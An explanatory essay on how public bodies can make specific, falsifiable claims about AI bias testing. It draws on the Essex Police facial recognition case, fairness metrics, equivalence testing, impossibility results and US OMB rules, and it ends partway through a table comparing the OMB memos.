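# Making Government Claims About AI Testing Specific Enough to Be Proved Wrong

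## What an assurance claim is and when it can be proved wrong

An assurance claim is a statement by a public body or a vendor that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a desired property or has passed a check. Public bodies use AI to match faces, score the risk that a prisoner will reoffend and summarise complaints from the public, and they often claim that these systems are accurate, fair or under regular review. *Fair by design* (2024), a paper on fairness in AI systems that support clinical decisions, defines assurance as establishing "justified confidence" in a claim by argument and evidence. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, uses the same three parts: claim, argument and evidence. An engineer who wants a regulator to accept that a nuclear plant is safe has to provide all three, but a public body describing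 its AI system to the public often provides only the claim.

A typical claim is "This system was tested for bias," which would be true even if the testers had found that the system wrongly flags one group five times as often as another. The claim omits the version of the software the testers ran and the task they ran it on, which may differ from the task the agency now gives it. It also omits which groups they compared, so they may have compared men with women and never looked at age or ethnicity. It gives no metric (the quantity measured, such as the difference between two groups' rates of false alarms), no result, and no threshold (the value at which the testers would have concluded that the system had failed).

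These gaps mattered in Essex, England, where the police use live facial recognition. Cameras scan passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist. In an assessment of how the technology might affect different groups, the force wrote that it had "carefully considered issues regarding bias and algorithmic injustice". It also made more definite claims. It wrote that a match threshold of 0.6 or above would equalise false positives across demographic groups, and it repeated its supplier's figure of 0.0006 for the algorithm's "bias differential", supposedly the lowest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had measured.

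In May 2025 a Computer Weekly reporter looked these up. *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment* traced the 0.6 to a test of an NEC algorithm, but the force had chosen software from Corsight, an Israeli firm. NIST's public data did not contain the figure 0.0006. They did contain an estimate that Corsight's algorithm produced 113 times as many false matches in the worst-affected group as in the least-affected one. At least 21 other algorithms had a lower ratio. The NIST metric also concerned one-to-one matching, as at a passport gate, whereas a police camera compares each face with a whole list and so has many more chances to make an error. The force had cited a US Department of Homeland Security test as evidence of equal performance, but that test examined bias in correct matches, not in false ones. Corsight called the facts in the article "partial, manipulated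 and misleading", but did not specify which.

The reporter could find these faults because the force had stated numbers and named their sources, whereas the sentence about careful consideration contained nothing to check.

### Falsifiability as a practical test

This contrast rests on falsifiability, an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) remarked that astrologers word their predictions so vaguely that the predictions "can hardly fail". Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, made the risky prediction that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could look for the displacement during an eclipse, and its absence would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that people testing it must agree beforehand which observations would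 refute it. For an assurance claim, the practical test is whether someone can name the observation that would make the claim false and say who could make that observation.

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks. The system's false positive rate is the share of honest claimants it flags. The agency states that, in a test of version 4 on last year's benefit claims, this rate for claimants over 60 was within 3 percentage points of the rate for younger claimants. A gap of 4 points would prove that statement false. Anyone with the test records could calculate the gap, and an outsider with access to the software and the benefit claims could run the test again. If only the vendor has the records, software and benefit claims, the agency's statement could in principle be proved wrong, but the public still has to take it on trust.

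The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper accepted that a single contrary observation is never enough to disprove a claim in practice, since the observer may have measured badly. He also required that other people be able to check the observation, and he compared the decision to accept it with a jury's verdict, which follows agreed rules and may be overturned by a later court. A gap of 4 points in a small sample could be chance, so an agency also has to decide in advance how much data it needs before it accepts that its claim is wrong.

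Deciding in advance also guards against a problem Popper described, in which admirers of a refuted theory rescue it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it after the fact. Essex Police told the reporter that its cameras had scanned 1.7 million faces with one false positive. It attributed the error to a low-quality photograph on the watchlist, not to bias. That may well be correct, and one error in so many scans is a low rate. But a single error cannot reveal a difference between groups in either direction, and the force did not say in its statement what pattern of errors would have counted as bias.

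A vague claim can still be true. Popper thought that untestable ideas could contain important truths, and an agency that writes only "tested for bias" may have tested with great care. But readers cannot distinguish it from an agency that did not. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) applies the same standard to AI companies. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged using evidence and arguments, and describes claims about AI development as "often too vague to be assessed" with publicly available information.

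### Process claims and outcome claims

A process claim, such as "Testing was conducted", states that somebody carried out a step, while an outcome claim, such as "The gap in error rates is under 3 points", states what the step found. Agencies and vendors tend to use the two interchangeably, although the claims need different evidence.

A process claim can be proved false, and that can have consequences. In January 2025 Essex Police conceded, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it had neither conducted nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing of its system. Had the force claimed otherwise, that reply would have disproved the claim. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled South Wales Police's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not properly considered how the technology might discriminate. The court described the equality duty on British public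 bodies as a "duty of process and not outcome", but one that still required them to take reasonable steps to find out what they did not yet know.

A reader can't learn how a system behaves from a process claim, even a true one. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets binding policy on federal agencies' use of AI, collects many such claims. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes the multiple-choice question "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" An agency whose test went badly can truthfully answer yes. *FactSheets* (2018), an earlier proposal for declarations that suppliers would publish about their AI services, also asks whether anyone checked the data for bias, but then asks for the method, the results (such as different error rates across groups), and the size of any bias before and after the supplier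 tried to reduce it.

Free-text answers are not always more informative. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found many Department of Justice entries where the answer to every question about safeguards was that the person responsible "relied on DOJ AI governance practices to evaluate impacts and risks". This answer names a procedure but does not give its results.

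It is still reasonable to ask about process. Whether a test took place is a yes-or-no question whose answer is easy to collect and fairly easy to check, and a test has to happen before anyone can report its result. Rules for a whole government also have to fit very different systems. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that the same OMB policy covers software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. They argue that such a policy must be specific enough for OMB to certify compliance and general enough for agencies to adapt. No single error threshold would suit both systems, which is a good reason for OMB not to set one centrally, but it does not explain why an agency should not choose and publish its own.

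Turning a process claim into an outcome claim also does not guarantee that it can be checked. Corsight advertised that it ranked "#1 in dark skin" based on a Homeland Security test. The department, which had run the test, replied that it did not know what "#1" referred to. The claim was about an outcome, but it named no metric, so even the department could not check it against its own data.

In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of assurance in UK and EU public services, Yorke (2026) points out that the existence of governance requirements does not show that a system's outputs are dependable. Yorke suggests that public bodies keep a short record for each use, listing the tested version and configuration, the cases included in the test and those left out, the results, the person responsible for the assessment, the triggers for further action and the properties nobody has tested. The study did not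 test this proposal.

### Who makes these claims, and where they appear

Agencies make assurance claims about the systems they run, vendors about the products they sell, and auditors about what they have examined. A claim may be passed on several times before it reaches the public, and each step takes the reader further from whoever ran the test. Corsight supplied test results from 2022 while Essex was buying the system. In January 2026, a neighbouring force, Kent Police (2026), listed results from NIST and Homeland Security in its own assessment. It marked them as coming from the supplier and also listed newer and more independent evidence.

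People rely on such claims for different decisions. A buyer is choosing a product, a legislature is deciding whether to permit or fund a use, and a court may have to rule on whether an agency met its duties. People whom the system flags have the most at stake and usually the least access to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that these people and their representatives deserve to be able to scrutinise the claims made to them.

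Most of the claims that matter here appear in three kinds of document. The first is an inventory, or register, in which a government describes the AI systems it uses or plans to use. The annual US federal inventory had 3,611 entries for 2025, each made up of an agency's answers to set questions. Because the entries are short and agencies write their own, claims in inventories tend to be brief and about process.

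An impact assessment is a longer document on a single system's likely effects, which the agency normally completes before using the system. The Essex assessment shows a typical weakness, which is that the agency may have no results of its own at that stage and may rely on whatever the vendor provides.

An audit is an examination by someone outside the team responsible for the system. Brundage and colleagues recommend third-party audits as an alternative to self-assessment. An auditor may check that the agency has the right policies on file, or may run the software on test data and measure its errors. Only the second kind of audit can support an outcome claim about the system.

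### What "bias" can mean

Even a claim with a number in it can mislead if the writer and reader define bias differently. In testing, bias usually means that the system makes mistakes more often for one group than for another. That is still ambiguous, because systems make more than one kind of mistake. The *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, by the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), uses two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system correctly recognises. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly matches. A system can have similar results across groups on one rate but not on the other. A missed match lets a wanted person walk past, while a false match may lead the police to stop someone who has done nothing.

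Unequal treatment, by contrast, means that the system, or the staff using it, applies a different rule to people because of the group they belong to, for instance by using race or age as an input to a score. OMB's inventory form has a question about which demographic variables a model uses. The answer does not show whether errors are unequal, since a model that never receives a person's race can still be wrong more often about one race than another. Equal error rates also do not show who faces the system in the first place. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, criticised the Essex assessment for ignoring how police choose the names on a watchlist. If some ethnic groups are over-represented in police databases, even a perfectly accurate camera will pick out more of their members.

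Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that a court reaches by applying a particular statute to the facts. An error gap may be evidence of discrimination but is not enough to prove it, and a system with no measurable gap may still break the law. Friedler and Selbst recount that the concern with bias in US federal policy grew largely out of civil rights work. They count the lower priority given to bias and equity as one of the two biggest changes when the Trump administration replaced OMB's AI policy in 2025.

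Finally, people often use "bias" to mean political slant, especially in chatbots whose answers favour one party or ideology. A tester would look for this by comparing the system's answers on contested questions, which would not measure false matches among older women. If an agency writes "tested for bias" without saying which of these four meanings it intends, different groups of readers will understand the claim differently.

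### Whether specific claims lead to corrections

Testing a precise claim takes money and staff, and an agency that publishes a figure gives its critics something to attack. The effort is worthwhile only if someone finds errors and the agency corrects them, and neither happens automatically. Brundage and colleagues accept that being able to verify claims would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and because someone must give developers a reason to act on the results. Das and colleagues likewise stress that documentation does not inherently make a system accountable to the public.

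Later events in Essex show how hard the question is to answer from a single case. The force commissioned a study from Cambridge University, which identified a bias linked to the true positive identification rate, according to ecda's *Notes of the Data Ethics Committee (DEC) meeting* (2025). The force stopped its deployments. A spokesperson said the force had worked with the supplier to review the results and "seek to update the software" (Liberty Investigates, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). NPL's results arrived three months after Cambridge's. According to a summary Essex Police (2026) gave in May, NPL found no statistically significant bias in either rate at the three match thresholds it examined, and fewer false alerts than the national limit of one per 1,000 faces.

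A test found a problem and the force acted on it, but it is much less clear that the exposure of its earlier claims contributed. Essex Police had already told Computer Weekly in May 2025 that it was working with Cambridge, but did not answer when asked when that work had begun. The pause followed a measurement the force itself had commissioned, and the public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the UK's data protection regulator, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported. According to Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people before the force stopped.

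The question is therefore whether more specific claims help people find and correct errors. The evidence would suggest that they do if outsiders had checked precise claims against data and found them wrong, agencies had changed or withdrawn the systems as a result, and this seemed to happen less often when claims were vague. The answer would more likely be no if agencies published exact figures showing large gaps between groups and kept using the systems unchanged.

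## The parts, metrics and statistics of a checkable bias claim

A benefits agency could replace "tested for bias" with a short statement that an outsider could check. The one below continues the invented fraud-flag example:

> In March 2026 the agency tested version 4 of its fraud flag, which picks out benefit claims for a manual check. It drew claims from 2025 at random and investigated each one fully, which gave it 5,000 honest claimants over 60 and 5,000 honest younger claimants. The flag picked out 10% of the older group and 8% of the younger group. The upper one-sided 95% confidence bound on the gap is 2.94 percentage points. The agency set a limit of 3 points in January, before the test. It will repeat the test every year and suspend the flag if the bound exceeds that limit.

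The statement has ten parts, and the claim becomes harder to prove wrong if the agency leaves any of them out.

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 4 | The vendor may have changed the software since the test |
| Use | Choosing claims for a manual check | Staff may use the same flag to stop payments, which nobody tested |
| Population | Benefit claims from 2025 | The test cases may have been easier than the real ones |
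| Groups | Claimants over 60 and younger claimants | The gap may lie between groups that nobody compared |
| Reference outcome | Fraud, as a full investigation decides it | Nobody can say which flags were mistakes |
| Metric | Difference in false positive rates | The agency can report whichever measure looks best |
| Threshold | 3 percentage points | Any result can count as a pass |
| Uncertainty | Upper bound of 2.94 points | A lucky result in a small sample looks like a good system |
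| Date | Limit set in January, test in March 2026 | The agency may have chosen the limit after seeing the result |
| Consequence of failure | The agency suspends the flag | A failed test changes nothing |

The Essex assessment got the first two wrong because the force relied on tests of another company's algorithm and of a different kind of matching.

The population can be hard to choose even in good faith. In an example from *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), a tester could compare the share of women among the firefighters who serve Brooklyn with the share of women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City, and the answers may differ. Some discrimination claims in US courts have failed because the comparison population was too broad. The agency would face a similar problem if it tested its flag only on claims that staff already found suspicious,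 since the honest people who made those claims may not resemble honest claimants in general.

Statistics cannot determine the threshold. Yorke reviewed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that the EU gives providers of AI systems substantial testing duties but leaves them important choices about measures and acceptance thresholds, which can be sensible when uses differ so much. It helps to express the threshold as a number of people, which someone at the agency should be willing to defend in public. For example, if 100,000 honest claimants are over 60, a gap of 3 percentage points means 3,000 more of them face a fraud check than if they were flagged at the same rate as younger claimants.

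### Four ways to count

Suppose 10,000 younger people claim the benefit and 1,000 of their claims are fraudulent. The flag picks out 600 of the fraudulent claims and 720 of the 9,000 honest ones.

| Metric | Formula | Younger claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged claims ÷ all claims | 1,320 ÷ 10,000 = 13.2% |
| False positive rate | flagged honest claims ÷ all honest claims | 720 ÷ 9,000 = 8% |
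| False negative rate | unflagged fraudulent claims ÷ all fraudulent claims | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |
| Precision | flagged fraudulent claims ÷ all flagged claims | 600 ÷ 1,320 = 45% |

The true positive rate is the share of fraudulent claims that the flag catches, here 60%. It equals 100% minus the false negative rate.

A selection rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's. The agency can easily calculate it from its own logs because it doesn't need to know who was honest. But the ratio doesn't distinguish mistakes from correct flags, so a group that commits more fraud will have a higher selection rate even if the flag makes no mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring or university admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for software that predicts reoffending.

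The other three metrics all need a reference outcome. An honest claimant has most reason to care about the false positive rate. An investigator who opens a flagged file wants to know the precision, the share of flagged files that contain fraud, which here is less than half. The false negative rate matters to whoever has to account for the money lost.

The choice also depends on what happens after the flag. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so a high score may benefit the person scored. If the agency used its software to offer advice to people at risk of debt, the harmful mistake would be to miss someone at risk, and a claim about false positives would not cover that.

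### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

The false positive rates in the example are 8% for the younger group and 10% for the older one. The difference is 2 points, and the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.80. But the agency could equally well use the same data to compare the shares of honest claimants who were not flagged, which are 92% and 90%. The lower share divided by the higher is 0.98.

If the agency uses a common test from research on algorithmic fairness, under which a ratio of 0.8 or less counts as "disparate impact", the choice of outcome determines whether the flag passes. It fails on the adverse outcome (a wrongful flag) and passes comfortably on the favourable one, where the ratio is 0.98. That ratio would fall to 0.8 only if the flag picked out 26.4% of honest older claimants, more than three times the rate for younger ones. Watkins and colleagues make the general point that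 swapping the favourable outcome for the adverse one produces a different metric. This matters most when the adverse outcome is rare, as it usually is in fraud detection.

Ratios of rare events can make a small gap look large. Rates of 0.1% and 0.2% give a ratio of 0.5, although they differ by only one person in a thousand. A limit on the difference can miss a large relative gap. Rates of 0.5% and 3% would meet a 3-point limit, even though one is six times the other. The agency can avoid both problems by publishing the two rates, from which anyone can calculate the ratio and the difference.

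The figure of 0.8 comes from US employment law. Four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted guidelines on hiring tests in 1978. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, and the employer may have to justify its procedure.

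People who borrow the number often leave out the guidelines' exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) found many ambiguities in the rule's definition and use. According to Watkins and colleagues, regulators with limited resources apply the rule out of court, while judges give more weight to significance tests and then hear the employer's justification. Researchers also changed the comparison. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, whereas the research definition uses the majority group, which need not have the highest rate.

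The rule covers only employment decisions, and compares people only by race, sex and ethnic group, so it would not apply to the fraud flag. The guidelines expressly exclude employers' duties under the federal law on age discrimination. An agency may still choose 0.8 as its own limit, but it should not present the result as a legal finding.

The rule's legal standing is also weakening. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in June that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence for intentional discrimination. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal government's personnel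 office then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November, effective January 2027. It adds that the statute on disparate impact stays in force and that private plaintiffs and states can still use it. Federal enforcement had already shrunk. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its field offices in September 2025 to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges.

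### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose the agency had tested only 200 honest claimants in each group. At the same rates, the flag would pick out 16 younger people and 20 older ones. A difference of four people could easily be due to chance.

The usual way to express this is a confidence interval, a range that a tester calculates so that it would contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. For two rates p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the approximate formula is:

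gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 200 people per group, the standard error is 2.86 percentage points, and the interval runs from about −3.6 to +7.6 points. The interval includes zero, so the agency could truthfully write that it found "no statistically significant difference". But the same data are compatible with a flag that wrongly picks out older people 7 points more often.

This wording is also easier to justify with a small test. The fewer people the agency examines, the wider the interval and the more likely it is to include zero. Huang and Hooker (2026) conclude in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that significance testing cannot provide positive evidence of fairness, since failing to find a violation may only mean that there was too little data. Essex Police used the same kind of wording in its summary of the National Physical Laboratory's results. "No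 statistically significant bias" may describe a thorough test, but a reader cannot learn from the phrase alone how large a gap the test could have missed.

Large samples create the reverse problem. With 5,000 honest claimants per group, the interval for the 2-point gap runs from 0.88 to 3.12, so the difference is statistically significant even if the agency and its critics agree that 2 points is tolerable. With a million per group, a gap of a tenth of a point would be significant. Most existing methods still test whether the difference is exactly zero on a fixed set of data, according to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026).

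### Showing that a gap is small enough

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as the limit, and the tester checks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. Huang and Hooker trace the method to drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two products behave alike, and failing to detect a difference is not enough.

The standard procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". With a limit of 3 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a gap of +3 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gap of −3 or less. The agency passes if the data rule out both. At the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. To calculate that interval, use the formula above with 1.645 in place of 1.96.

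With 5,000 honest claimants per group, the 90% interval runs from 1.06 to 2.94 points, so the agency passes. If it had promised that the whole 95% interval would lie within the limit, it would have failed, because that interval ends at 3.12. Both rules are valid, but the first, which is a one-sided 95% bound, has a 5% chance of passing a system whose true gap is exactly 3 points, while the second has a 2.5% chance. The agency has to fix the rule before seeing the data, because otherwise it could turn a failure into a pass by switching rules.

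The limit also determines how many people the agency must test. If the observed gap is 2 points, the agency needs about 4,430 honest claimants per group to pass the one-sided rule. If the observed gap is zero, it needs about 440. With 200 per group, the agency would fail even if the flag picked out exactly 8% of both groups, because the upper bound on the gap would still be about 4.5 points.

The choice of starting assumption is partly a legal one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares it to a presumption in law, with the evidence needed to overturn it as the burden of proof. In equivalence testing that burden falls on the agency. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, put it on the accuser for what they call violation certification. Their test presumes that the gap is within the limit, and declares a violation only if the lower confidence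 bound is above it. The fraud flag gets different verdicts depending on who has to prove what:

| Honest claimants per group | Is the difference from zero significant? | Can the agency show a gap under 3 points? | Can a critic show a gap over 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No | No | No |
| 5,000 | Yes | Yes, on the one-sided rule | No |

Nobody can prove anything from the small test in the first row, so Huang and Hooker recommend three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. An agency that reports only passes and failures has to count the small test as one or the other, and it has an obvious reason to call it a pass.

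Tang and colleagues also describe a more sensitive test for early warnings, which misses fewer real violations but raises more false alarms. It would suit an agency that monitors its own system and can investigate alarms with little effort, while a regulator about to impose a penalty would want the stricter test.

Testing many groups makes both errors more likely. If an agency runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there is no real difference in any of them, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tang and colleagues combine their strict test with a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. Small groups are a harder problem. If only 40 honest claimants belong to a particular combination of age, sex and ethnicity, one extra flag moves the rate by 2.5 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)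 shows that fixed thresholds often flag noise in such groups while missing significant gaps in larger ones. It proposes calculating the smallest gap a test could detect in a group of a given size. An agency could publish that figure for groups too small to test properly.

The formula for the uncertainty can matter as much as the threshold. Huang and Hooker examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for rating factors that act as a stand-in for race. The usual method compares two regressions as if they were independent, which overstates the uncertainty because both describe the same prices. It flagged none of the insurers. With the corrected formula, Huang and Hooker found a statistically significant effect for all 34 insurers, and for 16 of them the effect also exceeded the threshold for a substantial one. Because the data covered postcode areas and used estimates of race, they present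 the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any company. Still, an insurer using the usual method could have reported in good faith that the test flagged nothing.

### When fair by one metric means unfair by another

Suppose the agency improves its flag until it wrongly picks out 8% of honest claimants in both age groups and catches 60% of the fraud in both. Suppose also that fraud is twice as common among older claimants, at 20% against 10%. These shares are called base rates. For 10,000 claims in each group, the results would be:

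| | Younger claimants | Older claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged (60%) | 600 | 1,200 |
| Honest claims flagged (8%) | 720 | 640 |
| All flagged claims | 1,320 | 1,840 |
| Precision | 45% | 65% |

The agency can truthfully claim that its error rates are equal for younger and older people. A critic can reply, also truthfully, that more than half of the flags on younger people are wrong, compared with about a third of those on older people. Another critic could point out that the system flags 13.2% of younger claimants and 18.4% of older ones, a ratio of 0.72.

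Better software would not remove the conflict unless it stopped making mistakes. Chouldechova derived an equation that connects the metrics, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

Correct fraud flags make up a share of all claims equal to p times the true positive rate. For each correct flag, there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags' share of all claims by the honest share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the example, raising precision for younger claimants to 65% while still catching 60% of their fraud would require cutting their false positive rate to 3.6%. The rate for older claimants would still be 8%, leaving a gap of 4.4 points, which exceeds the agency's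 limit of 3.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the same records, on 6,150 people, and confirmed both findings. The reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

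Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the software gives each claim a probability of fraud. The scores are calibrated if, among claims with a score of 30%, about 30% are fraudulent in each group, and likewise for every other score. Two other desirable conditions are that honest people have the same average score in both groups, and that fraudulent people do too. All three conditions can hold together only if both groups have the same base rate of fraud or the predictions are perfect.

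The fraud example shows why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Suppose that in both groups, honest claimants have an average score of a and fraudulent claimants an average score of b. Then 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.10 for younger claimants, and 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.20 for older ones. The only solution is a = 0 and b = 1, so the software must give every honest claimant a score of 0 and every fraudulent one a score of 1.

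These results mean that an agency cannot promise fairness on every metric when base rates differ, and that a claim of "no bias" that names no metric is usually false on at least one. A bias claim need not be arbitrary, but the agency has to say which kind of equality it chose and why. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so the choice cannot be derived from the equation.

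### Whether the reference outcome is right

All the error rates above assume that the agency knows who committed fraud, but it has only records, such as investigators' findings, decisions to recover money and convictions. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, the thing one wants to measure, and its operationalisation, the quantity one records. Many disputes about fairness come from a mismatch between the two.

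A reliable measure gives similar results when someone repeats it, and a valid one captures what it is supposed to capture. Two fraud investigators who agree on every file are reliable, but they may share a mistaken idea of fraud. Yorke found a similar pattern when eight versions of a setup based on the language model GPT-4o sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. On 191 of the questions, all eight agreed with each other but disagreed with the human coders.

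*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several of the kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe, and most of them apply to the fraud label. The label has content validity if it covers everything that matters. A label based on undeclared income would leave out false identities. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, which the agency could check by sending a sample of files to a second team that does not know the first team's findings. It lacks discriminant validity if it also tracks something else. For instance, investigators might record more "fraud" among people with complicated claims because they make more honest mistakes on the form.

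Errors in the label can hide a real gap. In the original test, the flag wrongly picked out 500 of the 5,000 honest older claimants, or 10%. Suppose investigators tend to trust the flag when the claimant is old, and wrongly record 100 of those 500 as fraudulent. The records then show 400 mistakes among 4,900 honest people, a rate of 8.2%. The measured gap with younger claimants shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, and the flag's precision appears to improve. A larger sample would not reveal the problem, because the confidence interval covers only random sampling error.

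A more common difficulty is that agencies investigate only the claims they flag. They can then calculate precision, but not how much fraud they missed. If an agency counts everyone it did not investigate as honest, its false negative rate will appear to be zero in every group. To measure the actual rate, the agency must also investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. That costs money and subjects some honest people to a check, which is a real objection, but a fairly small sample is enough for many tests.

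The COMPAS figures have the same limitation, since the records contain only the reoffending that the authorities learned of. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high. A statement about error rates should therefore specify who decided the reference outcome, whether they could see the system's output, and which cases they never examined.

### Missing demographic data

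The agency can compare age groups because it needs a date of birth to pay the benefit. It may have no record of ethnicity or disability. Without those records it cannot calculate a rate for each group, and it may test only for the kinds of bias that are easy to measure.

The agency could ask a sample of claimants for their ethnicity, although people who distrust the agency may be less willing to answer. It could also estimate ethnicity, typically from surnames and neighbourhoods. Such proxy methods avoid collecting new sensitive data but put some people in the wrong group. Citing earlier work, Huang and Hooker warn that using estimated race biases the measured gap.

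Suppose two ethnic groups are of equal size, with true false positive rates of 8% and 12%, and the proxy randomly assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates are then 8.8% and 11.2%. The gap appears to be 2.4 points instead of 4, and with enough data the flag would pass a 3-point test. An agency that knew the proxy's error rate could correct for this by dividing 2.4 by 0.6. But the correction works only if the proxy's errors are unrelated to the flag. Neighbourhood may well influence both the estimate of a person's ethnicity and the chance of a fraud check, and then the measured gap could be too large or too small.

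Rules can give organisations a reason to keep the data. Under the US hiring guidelines, enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer has not kept the required records and a group is under-represented in its workforce. The EEOC's plans would weaken that incentive. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers and other organisations give workforce figures by race and sex. National Law Review describes a separate plan to drop the duty to keep records for analysing hiring procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

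Those rules apply to employers, so they would not give a benefits agency data on its claimants. The agency can still state accurately what data it lacks. For example, it could say, "The agency has not compared error rates by ethnicity, because it holds ethnicity data for only 12% of claimants." Someone could check the agency's records and prove this claim false if they contained ethnicity data for more claimants than that.

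## What the US federal rules require agencies to state

In March 2024 OMB, the White House budget office, set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), numbered M-24-10, required agencies to test and assess systems that could affect people's rights or safety, or else stop using them. In April 2025 the Trump administration's OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

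An agency can clearly breach either memo by, for example, skipping a required test, but it is much harder to think of a test result that would do so.

### Which systems the rules cover

M-24-10 had two categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a significant effect on their rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. M-25-21 replaced both categories with one, high-impact AI, but kept the principal-basis test. Friedler and Selbst judge that the rules still cover largely the same systems.

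Neither memo's list of definitions explains "principal basis". If the fraud flag picks out a claim and an investigator then decides whether to stop the payment, the agency could argue that the decision rests on the investigator's findings. The claimant could reply that nobody would have opened the file without the flag. Vought supports the claimant's reading when he writes that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But he adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive area without being a principal basis for the decision, which helps the agency. OMB does not ask agencies to gather evidence on this question, though they could, for instance by giving investigators similar files with and without the flag and measuring how often their decisions differ.

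Both memos also list purposes that OMB presumes to be covered, including detecting fraud in government services. In 2024 the presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, but in 2025 it applied only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. An agency that thinks its AI's fraud flag is not a principal basis can therefore argue that the presumption does not apply.

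| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practices | Nine for all covered AI, including a real-world test, an independent evaluation and a yearly review. Six more for rights-impacting AI, on discrimination (two), consultation, notice, appeals and opting out | Seven: testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, which OMB could extend by up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
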